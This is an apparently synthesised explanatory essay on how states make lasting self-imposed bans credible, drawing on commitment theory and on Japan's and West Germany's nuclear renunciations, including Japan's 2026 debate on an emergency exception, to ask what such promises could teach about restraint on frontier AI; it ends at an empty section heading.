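# Lasting self-imposed bans on dangerous AI capabilities, and what nuclear renunciation teaches about them

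## What is a self-binding norm, and why would a state bind itself?

A self-binding norm is a rule of restraint that a state adopts for itself and makes hard for later governments to drop. The clearest cases come from nuclear history. Several states, including Japan and West Germany, had the industry and scientists to build a nuclear weapon but promised not to, and the promises have held for decades. A declared decision to forgo something within reach is usually called renunciation. Some researchers now ask whether states could make comparable promises about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

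A government that can adopt a rule can usually repeal it, and so can the next government, which answers to other voters and may face other enemies. Others find a promise hard to believe when the promiser may later gain by breaking it, which political scientists call the commitment problem. The standard example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. The question is harder for states because the government that adopts a rule and the later one that wants to repeal it are both lawful, and the later one has the more recent mandate.

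### Policies, laws, treaties, norms and taboos

A policy is whatever a government currently does or intends, and a cabinet can change it quickly. Repealing a law requires the legislature, and repealing a constitutional provision usually requires a special majority. A treaty also involves foreign parties, who gave something in return and will notice if a state leaves, though many treaties allow a party to withdraw after giving notice.

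Norms differ from all of these because they are shared judgements about conduct. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) reports general agreement that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Breaking a norm brings disapproval, so norm-breakers explain themselves. The paper gives the example of the United States, which went to some trouble to justify keeping land mines in South Korea. Without an emerging norm against mines, it would have had nothing to justify. A norm can therefore exist without a law, and a law can remain in force long after people stop thinking it shameful to break. A taboo is a norm so strong that officials never raise the forbidden option, even to reject it.

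A self-binding norm can draw on any of these forms. A state may begin with a declaration, write it into statute and later sign a treaty. The norm is self-binding because the state itself arranges to face consequences if it reverses course. Technological restraint is a broader category. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by Matthijs Maas, defines it as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. A government that drops a weapons project because it costs too much has shown restraint, but nothing stops it from resuming the project when the budget grows.

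### Who binds whom

The best-known account of self-binding is the political theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), which calls it precommitment. Many writers have understood constitutions as a form of self-binding. On this view, which Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) summarises, a people adopts a constitution to protect itself against its own predictable tendency to decide unwisely. Spinoza drew an early parallel with the kings of Persia, who could not repeal a law once it was established, even though their subjects worshipped them as gods.

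Elster later came to doubt that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), he credits his change of mind largely to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that people in politics try to bind others, never themselves. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

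The same doubt applies to renunciation. A cabinet that forswears a weapon gives up little if it never wanted one. It instead constrains its successors, its generals and the opposition party, who may have had no say. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, sets out the democratic version of this objection by asking why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people living now. *Ulysses Rebound*, a doctoral thesis from York University, answers that this objection and the objection that a self-imposed constraint does not really bind both treat commitment as dependent on the agent's own will. The thesis argues that whether one is committed is often outside one's control. That seems right for states, at least as a description. A state is bound to the extent that courts, coalition partners, allies or inspectors can hold it to its commitment, so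 a renunciation that relies on nobody outside the cabinet is only a policy.

Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, separates non-strategic from strategic precommitment. A state precommits non-strategically to guard against its own later temptation, for example in a panic after a neighbour's weapons test. It precommits strategically to influence what others do. A neighbour that trusts the promise may decide not to build its own weapon, and an ally may offer protection in exchange. Finnemore and Sikkink add legitimacy and esteem as motives, since leaders want other governments and their own citizens to think well of them.

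### Making the promise believable

The strategic motive works only if others believe the promise. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling shows how to make a promise believable. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Simply saying that $16,000 is his limit won't persuade the seller. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also notes that the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. Bets with many people are harder to cancel, which is a reason for a state to register its promise with a parliament, a court and several foreign governments at once.

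The house buyer binds himself to get more from the other side, whereas a state that promises restraint does so to reassure it. Schelling compares this kind of promise to a corporation's legal right to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that nobody could sue could not borrow money or sign a contract. Similarly, a state that cannot credibly renounce a weapon cannot get whatever its neighbours would offer in return for that assurance.

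He argues that a party can pledge its reputation only if both the pledge and the outcome are public. When the outcome is hidden, the parties must base the bargain on something they can observe, even if it is not what they care about. A firm, for example, pays a salesman by sales because it cannot measure effort. If nothing suitable is observable, the parties can remove the temptation. Two countries that agree to make no military use of an island may have to destroy its usefulness.

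Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make themselves believed. A leader ties hands by arranging to be punished, typically by voters, for failing to follow through. A leader sinks costs by spending money up front, as when a government mobilises troops, which shows how much the government cares. In Fearon's game model, leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the same distinction to international institutions, which can influence states either by creating commitments or by serving as costly signals. In renunciation the two often overlap, since a government that demolishes an enrichment plant has both paid for the gesture and made it slower to resume enrichment.

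Political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) thinks this literature has misread what states do. In the *Introduction* to his book on tied hands, he argues that governments avoid binding themselves to fight because being dragged into the wrong war would do so much harm. He argues that they prefer instead to sink costs, which means spending resources up front to show commitment, and to keep an exit. He finds flexible language in every alliance treaty since 1945. Reiter limits the claim to commitments to go to war and leaves open the question of constitutions, so it does not directly refute self-binding by renunciation. But a similar worry applies there, since a state that gives up a weapon fears that it will one day need one and should be expected to look for an exit clause.

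### How a norm takes hold

Schelling and Fearon explain a single promise made at one time, while Finnemore and Sikkink describe how a rule spreads and becomes entrenched in three stages. During emergence, campaigners ("norm entrepreneurs") persuade a first group of states to adopt the rule. If enough join, a cascade follows, in which other states adopt it because they feel pressure to conform and care about their standing, even where nobody at home is asking for it. In the last stage, internalisation, the rule becomes so ordinary that people stop debating it, in large part because of professional training and habit.

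Finnemore and Sikkink's main case is women's suffrage. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, and some forty-eight followed in the next twenty years. The first twenty were about a third of the states then in existence. The campaign against land mines also took off when it had the support of about a third of states, 60 in May 1997. They acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens at that point, and that many norms never reach it.

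For dangerous technology, the number of states that adopt a norm probably matters less than the second condition, the support of "critical" states, without which the norm fails in its purpose. A pledge not to build a weapon means little from states that could not build it anyway. The suffrage figures also suggest that a state that binds itself before any cascade must do so mostly for domestic reasons.

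### When restraint holds

These ideas fit into one inequality. Restraint holds while

b < p × c + k

where b is the gain from breaking the rule, p the chance that others detect the breach, c the cost that their response imposes, and k the internal cost of reversal: the votes needed to repeal a law, the coalition that falls, the officials who resign, the plants that someone must rebuild. The numbers in the table are invented and serve only to show how the terms trade off.

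| b | p | c | k | p × c + k | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 12 | 5 | 11 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.2 | 12 | 5 | 7.4 | No |
| 10 | 0.2 | 12 | 8 | 10.4 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.2 | 24 | 5 | 9.8 | No |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 8 | No |

With k at 5, restraint requires a detection chance above (10 − 5) / 12, or about 42 per cent. Raising k to 8 lowers that threshold to about 17 per cent. If k stays at 5 and the chance of detection at 0.2, doubling the punishment from 12 to 24 is not quite enough, because the expected punishment is then only 4.8 and it must exceed 5. When p is zero, c drops out and the condition becomes b < k, so a promise that nobody can check depends on a small gain from breaking it or a high internal penalty.

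The value of k depends on whether a breach is public or secret. Much of what Fearon means by tied hands is the anger of an audience, and an audience can't be angry about a breach it doesn't know about. A government that cheats in secret therefore avoids both the lost election and the sanctions. It still faces the obstacles that secrecy does not remove, such as missing facilities, or engineers and officers who refuse an illegal order. So a renunciation that looks hard to reverse openly may be fairly easy to reverse secretly, and when a promise can't be verified, the value of k for a secret breach is the one that matters.

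The inequality also treats the state as a single calculating actor that knows the stakes. This suits a norm in its early stages better than an internalised one, which people follow without weighing costs and benefits. The terms can change too. If an ally withdraws its protection, b rises suddenly. And c counts only if the response comes in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a formal model of an AI pause around the delay before a response.

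### The nuclear bargain and the making of an AI model

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, turned separate acts of nuclear restraint into a general bargain. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the inspections and material accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, the treaty affirms their right to civilian nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Safeguards raise p in Schelling's manner, by measuring uranium and plutonium because nobody can measure intentions. A party may leave on three months' notice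 if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so the consequences of leaving, and not the text alone, have to keep members in the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

Building a frontier AI model starts with compute, which Gan describes as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs. In training, the developer, usually a private company, links thousands of specialised chips and runs them for weeks or months while a program adjusts the model's parameters, many billions of numbers, until the model predicts text and other data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. After this first large run, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, reward it for solving problems, and connect it to tools such as a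 web browser or a programming environment, all of which can add considerable ability. The finished model is a file that its owner can copy. If the owner publishes the parameters, the result is an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter. Gan notes that a laboratory uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so an inspector who sees a busy data centre cannot tell from that alone which of the three is going on.

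The gain from breaking a promise, b, also differs in AI because it includes ordinary commercial income as well as any military advantage. According to the essay in Verfassungsblog, states have undertaken or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In the wider history of technology, the reasons for such restraint range from cost and bureaucratic infighting to, in a few cases, concern about risk. Maas finds that states held back more readily when a technology would take a long time to develop, its payoff was uncertain and no intermediate product could be sold at a profit. Restraint was also more likely if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He judges these features absent or weaker in AI, where developers sell each model while they work on the next.

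## How did Japan and West Germany renounce nuclear weapons, and how firm are their promises now?

Japan and West Germany joined the NPT late and reluctantly. Both had signed by February 1970, and each then took more than five years to ratify. Both had already made narrower promises by then, Japan to its own voters and West Germany to the allies who were about to let it rearm. Governments in both countries added promises over decades, for different reasons, and some are far easier to undo than others.

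### Japan's energy law

The oldest part of Japan's renunciation is the Atomic Energy Basic Law, which the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed in December 1955. It limits atomic energy research and use to peaceful purposes. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and tens of millions of people signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Many Japanese scientists would work on reactors only if the state ruled out military use.

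The law was a legal obstacle to building a bomb, but how much it forbids depends largely on what "peaceful" means. In 1965 Kiichi Aichi, the minister for science and technology, told the Diet that the law did not allow nuclear engines in the navy's ships because such engines were not yet common in ordinary ships. The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, told a Diet committee on 1 December 2026 that the government's view had not changed (Hu, *Japan's Defence Minister Holds That Nuclear Submarines Are Not Unconstitutional*). By Aichi's reasoning, though, the law would allow nuclear engines in naval ships if they became common in merchant ships. In 2012 the Diet also added national security to the law's aims. Critics thought this could open the way to weapons, which the government denied.

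Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war, but governments since the late 1950s have held that it does not forbid nuclear weapons, provided they stay within the minimum needed for self-defence. A cabinet that wanted a bomb would have to change the energy law and leave the NPT but, on this reading, would not have to amend the constitution.

### Sato's three principles and the secret studies

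China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, less than a month before Eisaku Sato became Japan's prime minister. That December Sato told the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, that it was only common sense to have nuclear weapons if the other fellow had them. In January 1965 President Lyndon Johnson assured Sato in Washington that the United States would use its nuclear deterrent to defend Japan, a promise known as a nuclear umbrella.

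Sato made his public promise almost three years later, and it was about territory as much as weapons. Japan wanted back the islands that the United States had held since the war. The largest, Okinawa, housed American nuclear weapons, and the opposition asked whether they would stay. On 11 December 1967 Sato told the Diet that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Early in 1968 he made these three principles part of a wider policy that also included relying on the American nuclear deterrent, and Japan has kept both ever since. In private Sato was less committed, and told another American ambassador in 1969 that the principles were nonsense.

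Meanwhile the cabinet's intelligence office was paying four academics to study whether Japan should build a bomb. They delivered a technical report in September 1968 and a strategic one in January 1970. They found that Japan could make a small number of plutonium weapons without great difficulty, though it lacked a reprocessing plant and suitable missiles, and a full deterrent force would cost far more. They gave more weight to the strategic objections. Japan's population and industry are concentrated in a few cities, which a handful of hydrogen bombs could destroy, so a small arsenal would not deter a larger power. It would also alarm China and the Soviet Union, damage relations with the United States and divide the public at home. The group concluded that Japan was safer relying on American nuclear protection. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun revealed the studies in 1994.

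The studies are good evidence that officials seriously considered nuclear weapons and concluded that they weren't worthwhile. That conclusion depended on circumstances, above all the US nuclear umbrella, and officials took care to keep the option open. *Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Foreign Ministry paper of September 1969 that advised Japan not to restrict its "economic and technological potential to produce nuclear weapons". China is a party to the present dispute, but the ministry's paper is genuine, and the Japanese press has discussed it since the 1990s.

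### The Diet resolutions and the NPT

Sato's words did not bind the next prime minister. The opposition won a firmer commitment in November 1971, when the government needed the Diet to approve the agreement returning Okinawa. Two smaller parties agreed to attend the vote if the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) supported a resolution on the three principles, and the lower house passed it. The Diet has reaffirmed the principles several times since, as the disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026) notes in *The Three Non-Nuclear Principles and Nuclear Submarines*, and politicians of most parties call them *kokuze*, a settled national policy. But they have never become a statute, and no court can enforce a resolution, which only records a chamber's opinion.

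Joining the NPT turned part of Japan's non-nuclear policy into a promise to other countries. Japan signed on 3 February 1970 but did not ratify until June 1976, because LDP conservatives did not want to give up the nuclear option for good and the nuclear industry feared that inspectors would treat Japanese plants more harshly than European ones. The NPT covered Japan's pledges not to possess or produce nuclear weapons, but no treaty covered its pledge not to let them into the country. A non-nuclear state breaks the NPT only if it makes nuclear weapons or takes control of them, so an American warship could carry them into a Japanese port without putting Japan in breach.

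### What "introduction" meant in practice

That third principle was also the one Japanese governments did not keep. When the United States and Japan revised their security treaty in January 1960, Washington agreed to consult Tokyo before introducing nuclear weapons. A confidential record from the same month stated that this would not affect existing procedures for visits by American ships and aircraft. Washington took "introduction" to mean placing weapons on land. In 1963 Reischauer explained this reading to Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira, and Japan did not contest it. For decades ministers told the Diet that no nuclear-armed ship could have visited, because the United States had never asked for consultation.

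A second understanding concerned Okinawa. In November 1969 Sato and President Richard Nixon announced that the island would return to Japan without nuclear weapons. They also signed a secret minute that allowed the United States to bring the weapons back in a great emergency after consulting Japan, which would agree without delay. Sato kept his copy at home, and his family still had it forty years later.

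The question lost most of its practical importance in 1991, when the United States decided to take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. In 2009 the Democratic Party of Japan took power from the LDP, and its foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, ordered an inquiry. His expert panel concluded in March 2010 that the two governments had a tacit agreement on port calls. It did not count the Okinawa minute as a secret pact, partly because Sato seemed not to have told his successors about it.

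On 17 March 2010, Okada told a Diet committee that a situation might arise in which Japan could not be kept safe unless a nuclear-armed ship made a temporary port call. In that case, as Kawasaki quotes him, the government of the day would stake its political fate on the decision and explain it to the people. Every government since has repeated this position.

The episode is the clearest example from either country of a promise that outsiders could not check. Japanese governments got credit for the third principle while the ships protected the country.

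### The plutonium

Japan also kept the material for a bomb. Its power companies had spent fuel reprocessed to extract plutonium, which they planned to reuse as reactor fuel, but the reactors meant to burn it came into use slowly or not at all. Japan had about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to Global Times, which cites the latest official figure, from a Cabinet Office report of 5 August 2026. Global Times says this would be enough for some 5,500 warheads, which is roughly right by the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard of 8 kilograms per weapon. But official reports from recent years show about four fifths of the stock in Britain and France, where the fuel was reprocessed, and less than nine tonnes in Japan, under inspection.

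Nine tonnes of plutonium would still be enough for more than a thousand weapons by the same measure. Japan's plutonium is central to its nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one. Japan would also need to design and test a warhead, and its reactor-grade plutonium is harder to work with than weapons-grade plutonium. In 2018 Japan's Atomic Energy Commission promised not to let the country's stock grow beyond its level at the time, about 47 tonnes, but this limit is also self-imposed and the commission can revise it.

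### West Germany's promise to its allies

West Germany made its first promise in exchange for permission to form an army. In August 1954 the French parliament rejected a plan to place German troops in a joint European force, so the Western allies had to find another way to rearm the country. At a conference in London that autumn, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The allies annexed his declaration to the treaties that admitted the country to NATO and the Western European Union in May 1955, and they set up an agency within the Western European Union to monitor compliance.

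West Germany's declaration covered only manufacture on German soil, so the country remained free to buy a nuclear weapon or help make one abroad. The declaration did not affect the American warheads that began arriving in the country in 1955. Adenauer later wrote that the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had told him at the conference that it would hold only as long as circumstances stayed the same, and that he had agreed.

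Within three years his government was exploring ways to use this gap. In November 1957 the defence ministers of France, Italy and West Germany signed a secret protocol on joint arms work that included nuclear weapons. In April 1958 they agreed to share the cost of a uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in France, with France and West Germany each paying 45 per cent and Italy 10. Because the plant would be in France, West Germany could take part without breaking the letter of the 1954 declaration. The promise held in this instance because Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in June 1958, wanted a purely French bomb and ended the project.

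West Germany settled for what NATO calls nuclear sharing. In March 1958 the Bundestag, its parliament, voted to equip the armed forces with modern weapons, which meant aircraft and missiles able to carry American warheads. The United States kept control of the warheads. Germany still has this arrangement, with American bombs stored at Büchel air base.

### From the NPT to reunification

The NPT would permanently close the gaps in West Germany's renunciation, and the German right opposed it. Adenauer, by then retired, compared it to the Morgenthau Plan, the wartime proposal to strip Germany of its industry. Franz Josef Strauss, who had signed the 1957 protocol as defence minister, called it a new Versailles. Officials feared that inspectors would spy on German reactor firms, and others wanted to keep open the option of a future European nuclear force. The governing coalition of Christian and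 Social Democrats could not agree to sign.

Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat, became chancellor in October 1969 and signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) the next month. His government declared that the treaty must not obstruct European unification. The United States had already told its allies that a true federal European state could inherit the nuclear status of France or Britain, but that a looser union could not. West Germany ratified the treaty in May 1975. It had previously promised only not to make nuclear weapons at home. The NPT also barred it from acquiring them anywhere, so an arrangement like the one of 1957 would now have been illegal if it gave West Germany weapons of its own.

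German law added penalties for individuals. The War Weapons Control Act of 1961 required a federal licence for making or moving weapons of war, and in 1990 the Bundestag added a ban on developing, producing or acquiring nuclear weapons, or helping others do so. Offenders face one to five years in prison, or more in serious cases, and the ban also applies to Germans abroad. The act exempts weapons that NATO members control or have made for them. Without that exemption, the airmen at Büchel would be committing a crime. Japan's energy law is less specific than the German act.

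Germany made its strongest promise at reunification. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France still held rights over Germany from 1945, which they gave up in the Two Plus Four Treaty of September 1990. In Article 3, the two German states reaffirmed their promise not to make, possess or control nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and declared that a united Germany would keep it. The treaty has no withdrawal clause. Article 5 bars foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany. The treaty behind Adenauer's declaration ended in 2011, when the members of the Western European Union dissolved the organization, but this mattered little because Germany's later promises were broader.

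### Japan's emergency exception of 2026

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took office in October 2025 and announced that she would revise the country's three main security documents by the end of 2026. The current security strategy states that the policy of adhering to the three non-nuclear principles will not change, as Oh reports in *Japan's Three Non-Nuclear Principles Waver*. Takaichi asked for the word "adhere" to be dropped when she was a minister and the strategy was being written, according to a Sankei Shimbun report summarised in Hung's *Japan Considers Adding an Emergency Exception* (2026). In a later book she accepted the promises not to possess or produce nuclear weapons, but she found it unrealistic to refuse them entry while relying on the American nuclear umbrella, as Báo Mới reports in *Japan Leaves Open a Review of Its Non-Nuclear Principle*.

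On 14 October 2026 she told the lower house's budget committee that there was room to consider how the government expressed its position. Kawasaki notes that within days Nikkei reported that the government and the ruling parties were considering a reference to Okada's statement in the revised documents. *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported on 10 November that the government was considering an exception for emergencies while keeping the three principles, and was leaning towards including the substance of Okada's statement in some form. *Draft Exception to "No Introduction"* (2026), from the broadcaster NCC Nagasaki, reported that a senior official asked how long the government could keep citing "the Okada answer" and wanted the Takaichi government to have words of its own.

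Supporters can fairly say that this would only put in writing the position every cabinet has held since 2010. The communist lawmaker Taku Yamazoe disagrees. At a committee hearing on 19 November, he accused the government of quoting Okada selectively, according to *No Cherry-Picking of the Answer* (2026) in his party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. The accusation has some merit, because Okada described a decision that a future government might have to make at the risk of losing power. An exception approved in advance would let that government point to an existing policy, which would reduce that risk.

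The argument for the change is that the third principle weakens the protection that lets Japan accept the other two. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, in *Unbolting the "Nuclear Ban"*, reports that Takaichi sees a contradiction between following the principles and relying on American nuclear forces that might need to use Japanese ports. The question may become practical again in the 2030s, when American submarines with nuclear-armed cruise missiles could call at Japanese ports, according to an Asahi Shimbun forecast cited by Báo Mới. The foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, argued in October that the threats to Japan had changed considerably since 2010.

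Takaichi's party, the LDP, is split between members who support a revision and others who think it premature, according to an NHK report cited by Minval Politika in *Japan Will Review Its Ban on Bringing In Nuclear Weapons*. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Dispute Grows in Japan's Governing Party over Loosening Nuclear Weapons Policy* that the disagreement was growing by 13 November. Hung writes that many of the LDP's defence specialists see little point in the change, because the United States neither confirms nor denies that a given ship carries nuclear weapons, so Japan would never learn that it had to make the exception. A Foreign Ministry official thought the risks outweighed the benefits because of how other countries would react. The LDP's coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, wants nuclear-armed ships to be able to call in peacetime as well, Segye Ilbo reports. Hung adds that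 the party would like Japan to start considering nuclear sharing similar to Germany's, though Takaichi has rejected sharing.

The government is also revising its rules on arms exports. Their preamble says that Japan will observe the three non-nuclear principles and will not become a military power that threatens others. Wu (2026), in *"Weakening" the Three Non-Nuclear Principles?*, cites a Kyodo News report of 18 November that the government proposes to delete both statements because it sees no direct connection between the nuclear one and exports. References to Japan's history as a peaceful nation and to an exclusively defensive posture would stay. The deletion would have no legal effect on nuclear weapons, but UA.News reports in *Japan considers changing non-nuclear reference in arms transfer rules* that a former LDP minister objected to it. He or she said that the reference had never hindered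 exports and that removing it could do more harm than good at home and abroad.

In early December 2026 the final text had not appeared. An expert panel was due to report as early as 7 December, and the cabinet planned to approve the documents in the middle or second half of the month. Jiji Press reports in *Japan Panel to Seek Comprehensive Decision on Nuclear-Powered Submarines* that the panel's draft calls on Japan to keep the basic philosophy of the principles. Segye Ilbo adds that the draft mentions the case for revising "no introduction" only in a note. The panel's position may not settle much, because a senior official told Yomiuri Shimbun that the prime minister cared more about this issue than about any other part of the revision, and that her wishes would decide it in the end.

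Opponents worry about what an exception would lead to. Takeshi Yamakawa, a 90-year-old survivor of the Nagasaki bomb, told NCC Nagasaki that exceptions tend to gain strength once they exist. Hu reports that the new documents are to announce research into nuclear-powered submarines, to be concluded early, which gives this worry some support. A submarine reactor is not a weapon, but Japan could hardly order one for its navy without revising Aichi's reading of "peaceful" in the 1955 law.

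### Germany's debate on a European deterrent

The German debate also concerns other countries' weapons. Days before the February 2025 election, Friedrich Merz, the future chancellor, said Germany should talk to Britain and France about extending their nuclear protection because it could no longer count on the United States. President Emmanuel Macron offered a strategic debate the following month. In June, Jens Spahn, who leads Merz's parliamentary group, went further and called for a European nuclear umbrella in which Germany would have a leading role.

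Merz told the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 that he had begun confidential talks with Macron. He said Germany would keep its legal obligations and that any arrangement would be part of NATO's nuclear sharing. In March Macron announced that France would let allies take part in exercises of its nuclear forces and might temporarily station nuclear-capable aircraft in their countries. He said the French president alone would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. France and Germany set up a joint steering group on nuclear questions.

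None of this would give Germany a weapon or control over one. French aircraft on a western German base would raise much the same legal questions as the American bombs at Büchel, though Article 5 would keep them out of the east. Helping to pay for French warheads would be a harder case. Germany would neither possess nor control them, but lawyers would have to argue over whether it was taking part in their manufacture.

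### How hard each promise is to undo

| Promise | What it covers | What it would take to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's security documents and arms-export preamble | Restate the three principles | A government decision |
| Japan's three principles and Diet resolutions | Possession, production, introduction | A cabinet willing to pay the political price |
| Atomic Energy Basic Law | Any use that is not peaceful | An act of the Diet |
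| War Weapons Control Act | Development, production and acquisition, except for NATO allies' weapons | An act of the Bundestag |
| NPT, for both countries | Manufacture, acquisition, control | Three months' notice, with reasons given to the other parties and the UN Security Council |
| Two Plus Four Treaty, Article 3 | Manufacture, possession, control | In practice, the consent of the United States, Russia, Britain and France |

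Japan is loosening its promise not to allow nuclear weapons into the country, the one promise in which no foreign government has a legal stake. The United States, the ally most concerned, never accepted this promise as Japanese voters understood it and would gain from an exception. The promises not to possess or produce nuclear weapons are harder to break. A Japanese government that wanted a bomb would have to change the energy law in public and leave the NPT, and its power industry would suffer. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States can stop nuclear cooperation and demand back the material it has supplied if Japan ends international safeguards. Takaichi has said that she wants neither a Japanese bomb nor a shared one, and the plans reported so far leave the promises on possession and production unchanged.

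Germany has fewer restrictions to relax than Japan, because it never promised to keep allied nuclear weapons out of the west of the country. Its promise not to have its own is stronger on paper than Japan's, since Germany can leave the NPT by itself but not the Two Plus Four Treaty. Leaving that treaty would require the consent of several powers, including Russia, which Germans now want to deter. A German government that wanted to leave would probably argue that Russia's war against Ukraine had changed the circumstances in which Germany made its promise, the condition that Dulles mentioned to Adenauer in 1954. That argument is valid in international law only in narrow cases, and Germany would also have to persuade the other three powers, all of them allies.

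## Why do states that could build nuclear weapons abstain?

Far fewer states have nuclear weapons than governments once feared. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that as many as twenty-five more might acquire them within a decade. Earlier that year, the US Defense Department had predicted only eight more, because it expected cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, foreign reactions and moral pressure to deter the rest (Knox and Squassoni, 2021). Even that prediction was too high. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

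*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 states that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen of them launched one (another published summary of the paper gives sixteen). Ten acquired deliverable weapons, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled them. The other 21 states stopped short, about fourteen while they were still studying the idea and about seven with a programme under way.

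Most statistical work also sorts states into those that explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, according to Gartzke and Kroenig's overview of the research. The usual definitions come from a 2004 article by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. A state explores nuclear weapons when its leaders authorise a study of them or link atomic research to the military. It pursues them when cabinet-level officials decide to build them, or when it develops technology that has no other use. It acquires them when it explodes a device or holds a complete weapon.

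These categories don't show how often states stopped and restarted their programmes. In her research on nuclear reversal, Lisa Koch therefore studies individual decisions to speed up or slow down a programme. She finds that political, legal and moral constraints on these decisions tightened after 1964 and again after 1974. Some states also stop but keep the ability to resume, which Levite calls nuclear hedging in *Never Say Never Again*. Japan, with its plutonium, is the best-known example.

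Researchers offer five main explanations for why states abstain. In the earlier inequality, some concern the gain from a breach, some the expected punishment, and some the internal cost of reversal.

### Protection by an ally

An ally's protection reduces what a state would gain from its own bomb. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue that a state acquires nuclear weapons only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if the weapons would add more to its security than the programme costs. It has the opportunity if its enemies would consider a preventive attack on the programme worse than living with a nuclear-armed rival.

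An ally's protection makes nuclear weapons less useful to a state, but it also deters enemies from attacking the state's laboratories while it builds them. A firm guarantee therefore prevents proliferation, whereas a doubtful one can encourage it by leaving the state with a reason to want its own weapons and enough protection to build them.

Debs and Monteiro find that the historical record fits this theory. No state has acquired nuclear weapons without seeing a serious threat to its security, and no weak state has done so without a great-power protector. Iraq, which was weak and had no protector, suffered air strikes, sanctions and finally an invasion. Protected states built weapons only if they had security aims that their protector did not reliably cover. Japan is the best case for the theory, because even in secret studies its government preferred American protection to a Japanese bomb.

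The hardest cases to explain are allies that wanted a bomb despite American protection. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, reports that, by the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons. They included Britain, France, West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which hosted American troops and nuclear weapons. Panda (2025), in *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation*, recounts that Charles de Gaulle asked Kennedy in 1961 whether the United States would be ready to trade New York for Paris. Debs and Monteiro's theory can explain France, which wanted its own foreign policy. Miller thinks it cannot explain West Germany, because the United States shared West Germany's only serious threat, the Soviet Union, and had given it perhaps the strongest commitment in American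 history.

Gerzhoy's twelve states are 44 per cent of the 27. If all twelve are also among Bleek's 31, only 19 of the other 165 or so states took the same step, about 12 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two lists cover different periods. The United States gave guarantees mainly to states with dangerous neighbours, which already had the most reason to want nuclear weapons, so the higher rate does not mean that protection makes states want them.

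Researchers have used statistics to try to separate the effect of security guarantees from the effect of neighbours. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combine an analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and find that guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to proliferate. Narang finds that states with precise, well-institutionalised alliances with a nuclear power spend less on defence and are less likely to pursue nuclear weapons themselves.

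*How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* points out that a credible guarantee can also make an ally fear that its protector will use nuclear weapons and drag it into a war it does not want. The ally may then distance itself from the protector, limit what the protector can do, or build up its own forces. This could explain why some states accept nuclear protection but refuse to host the weapons.

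### Threats from the same ally

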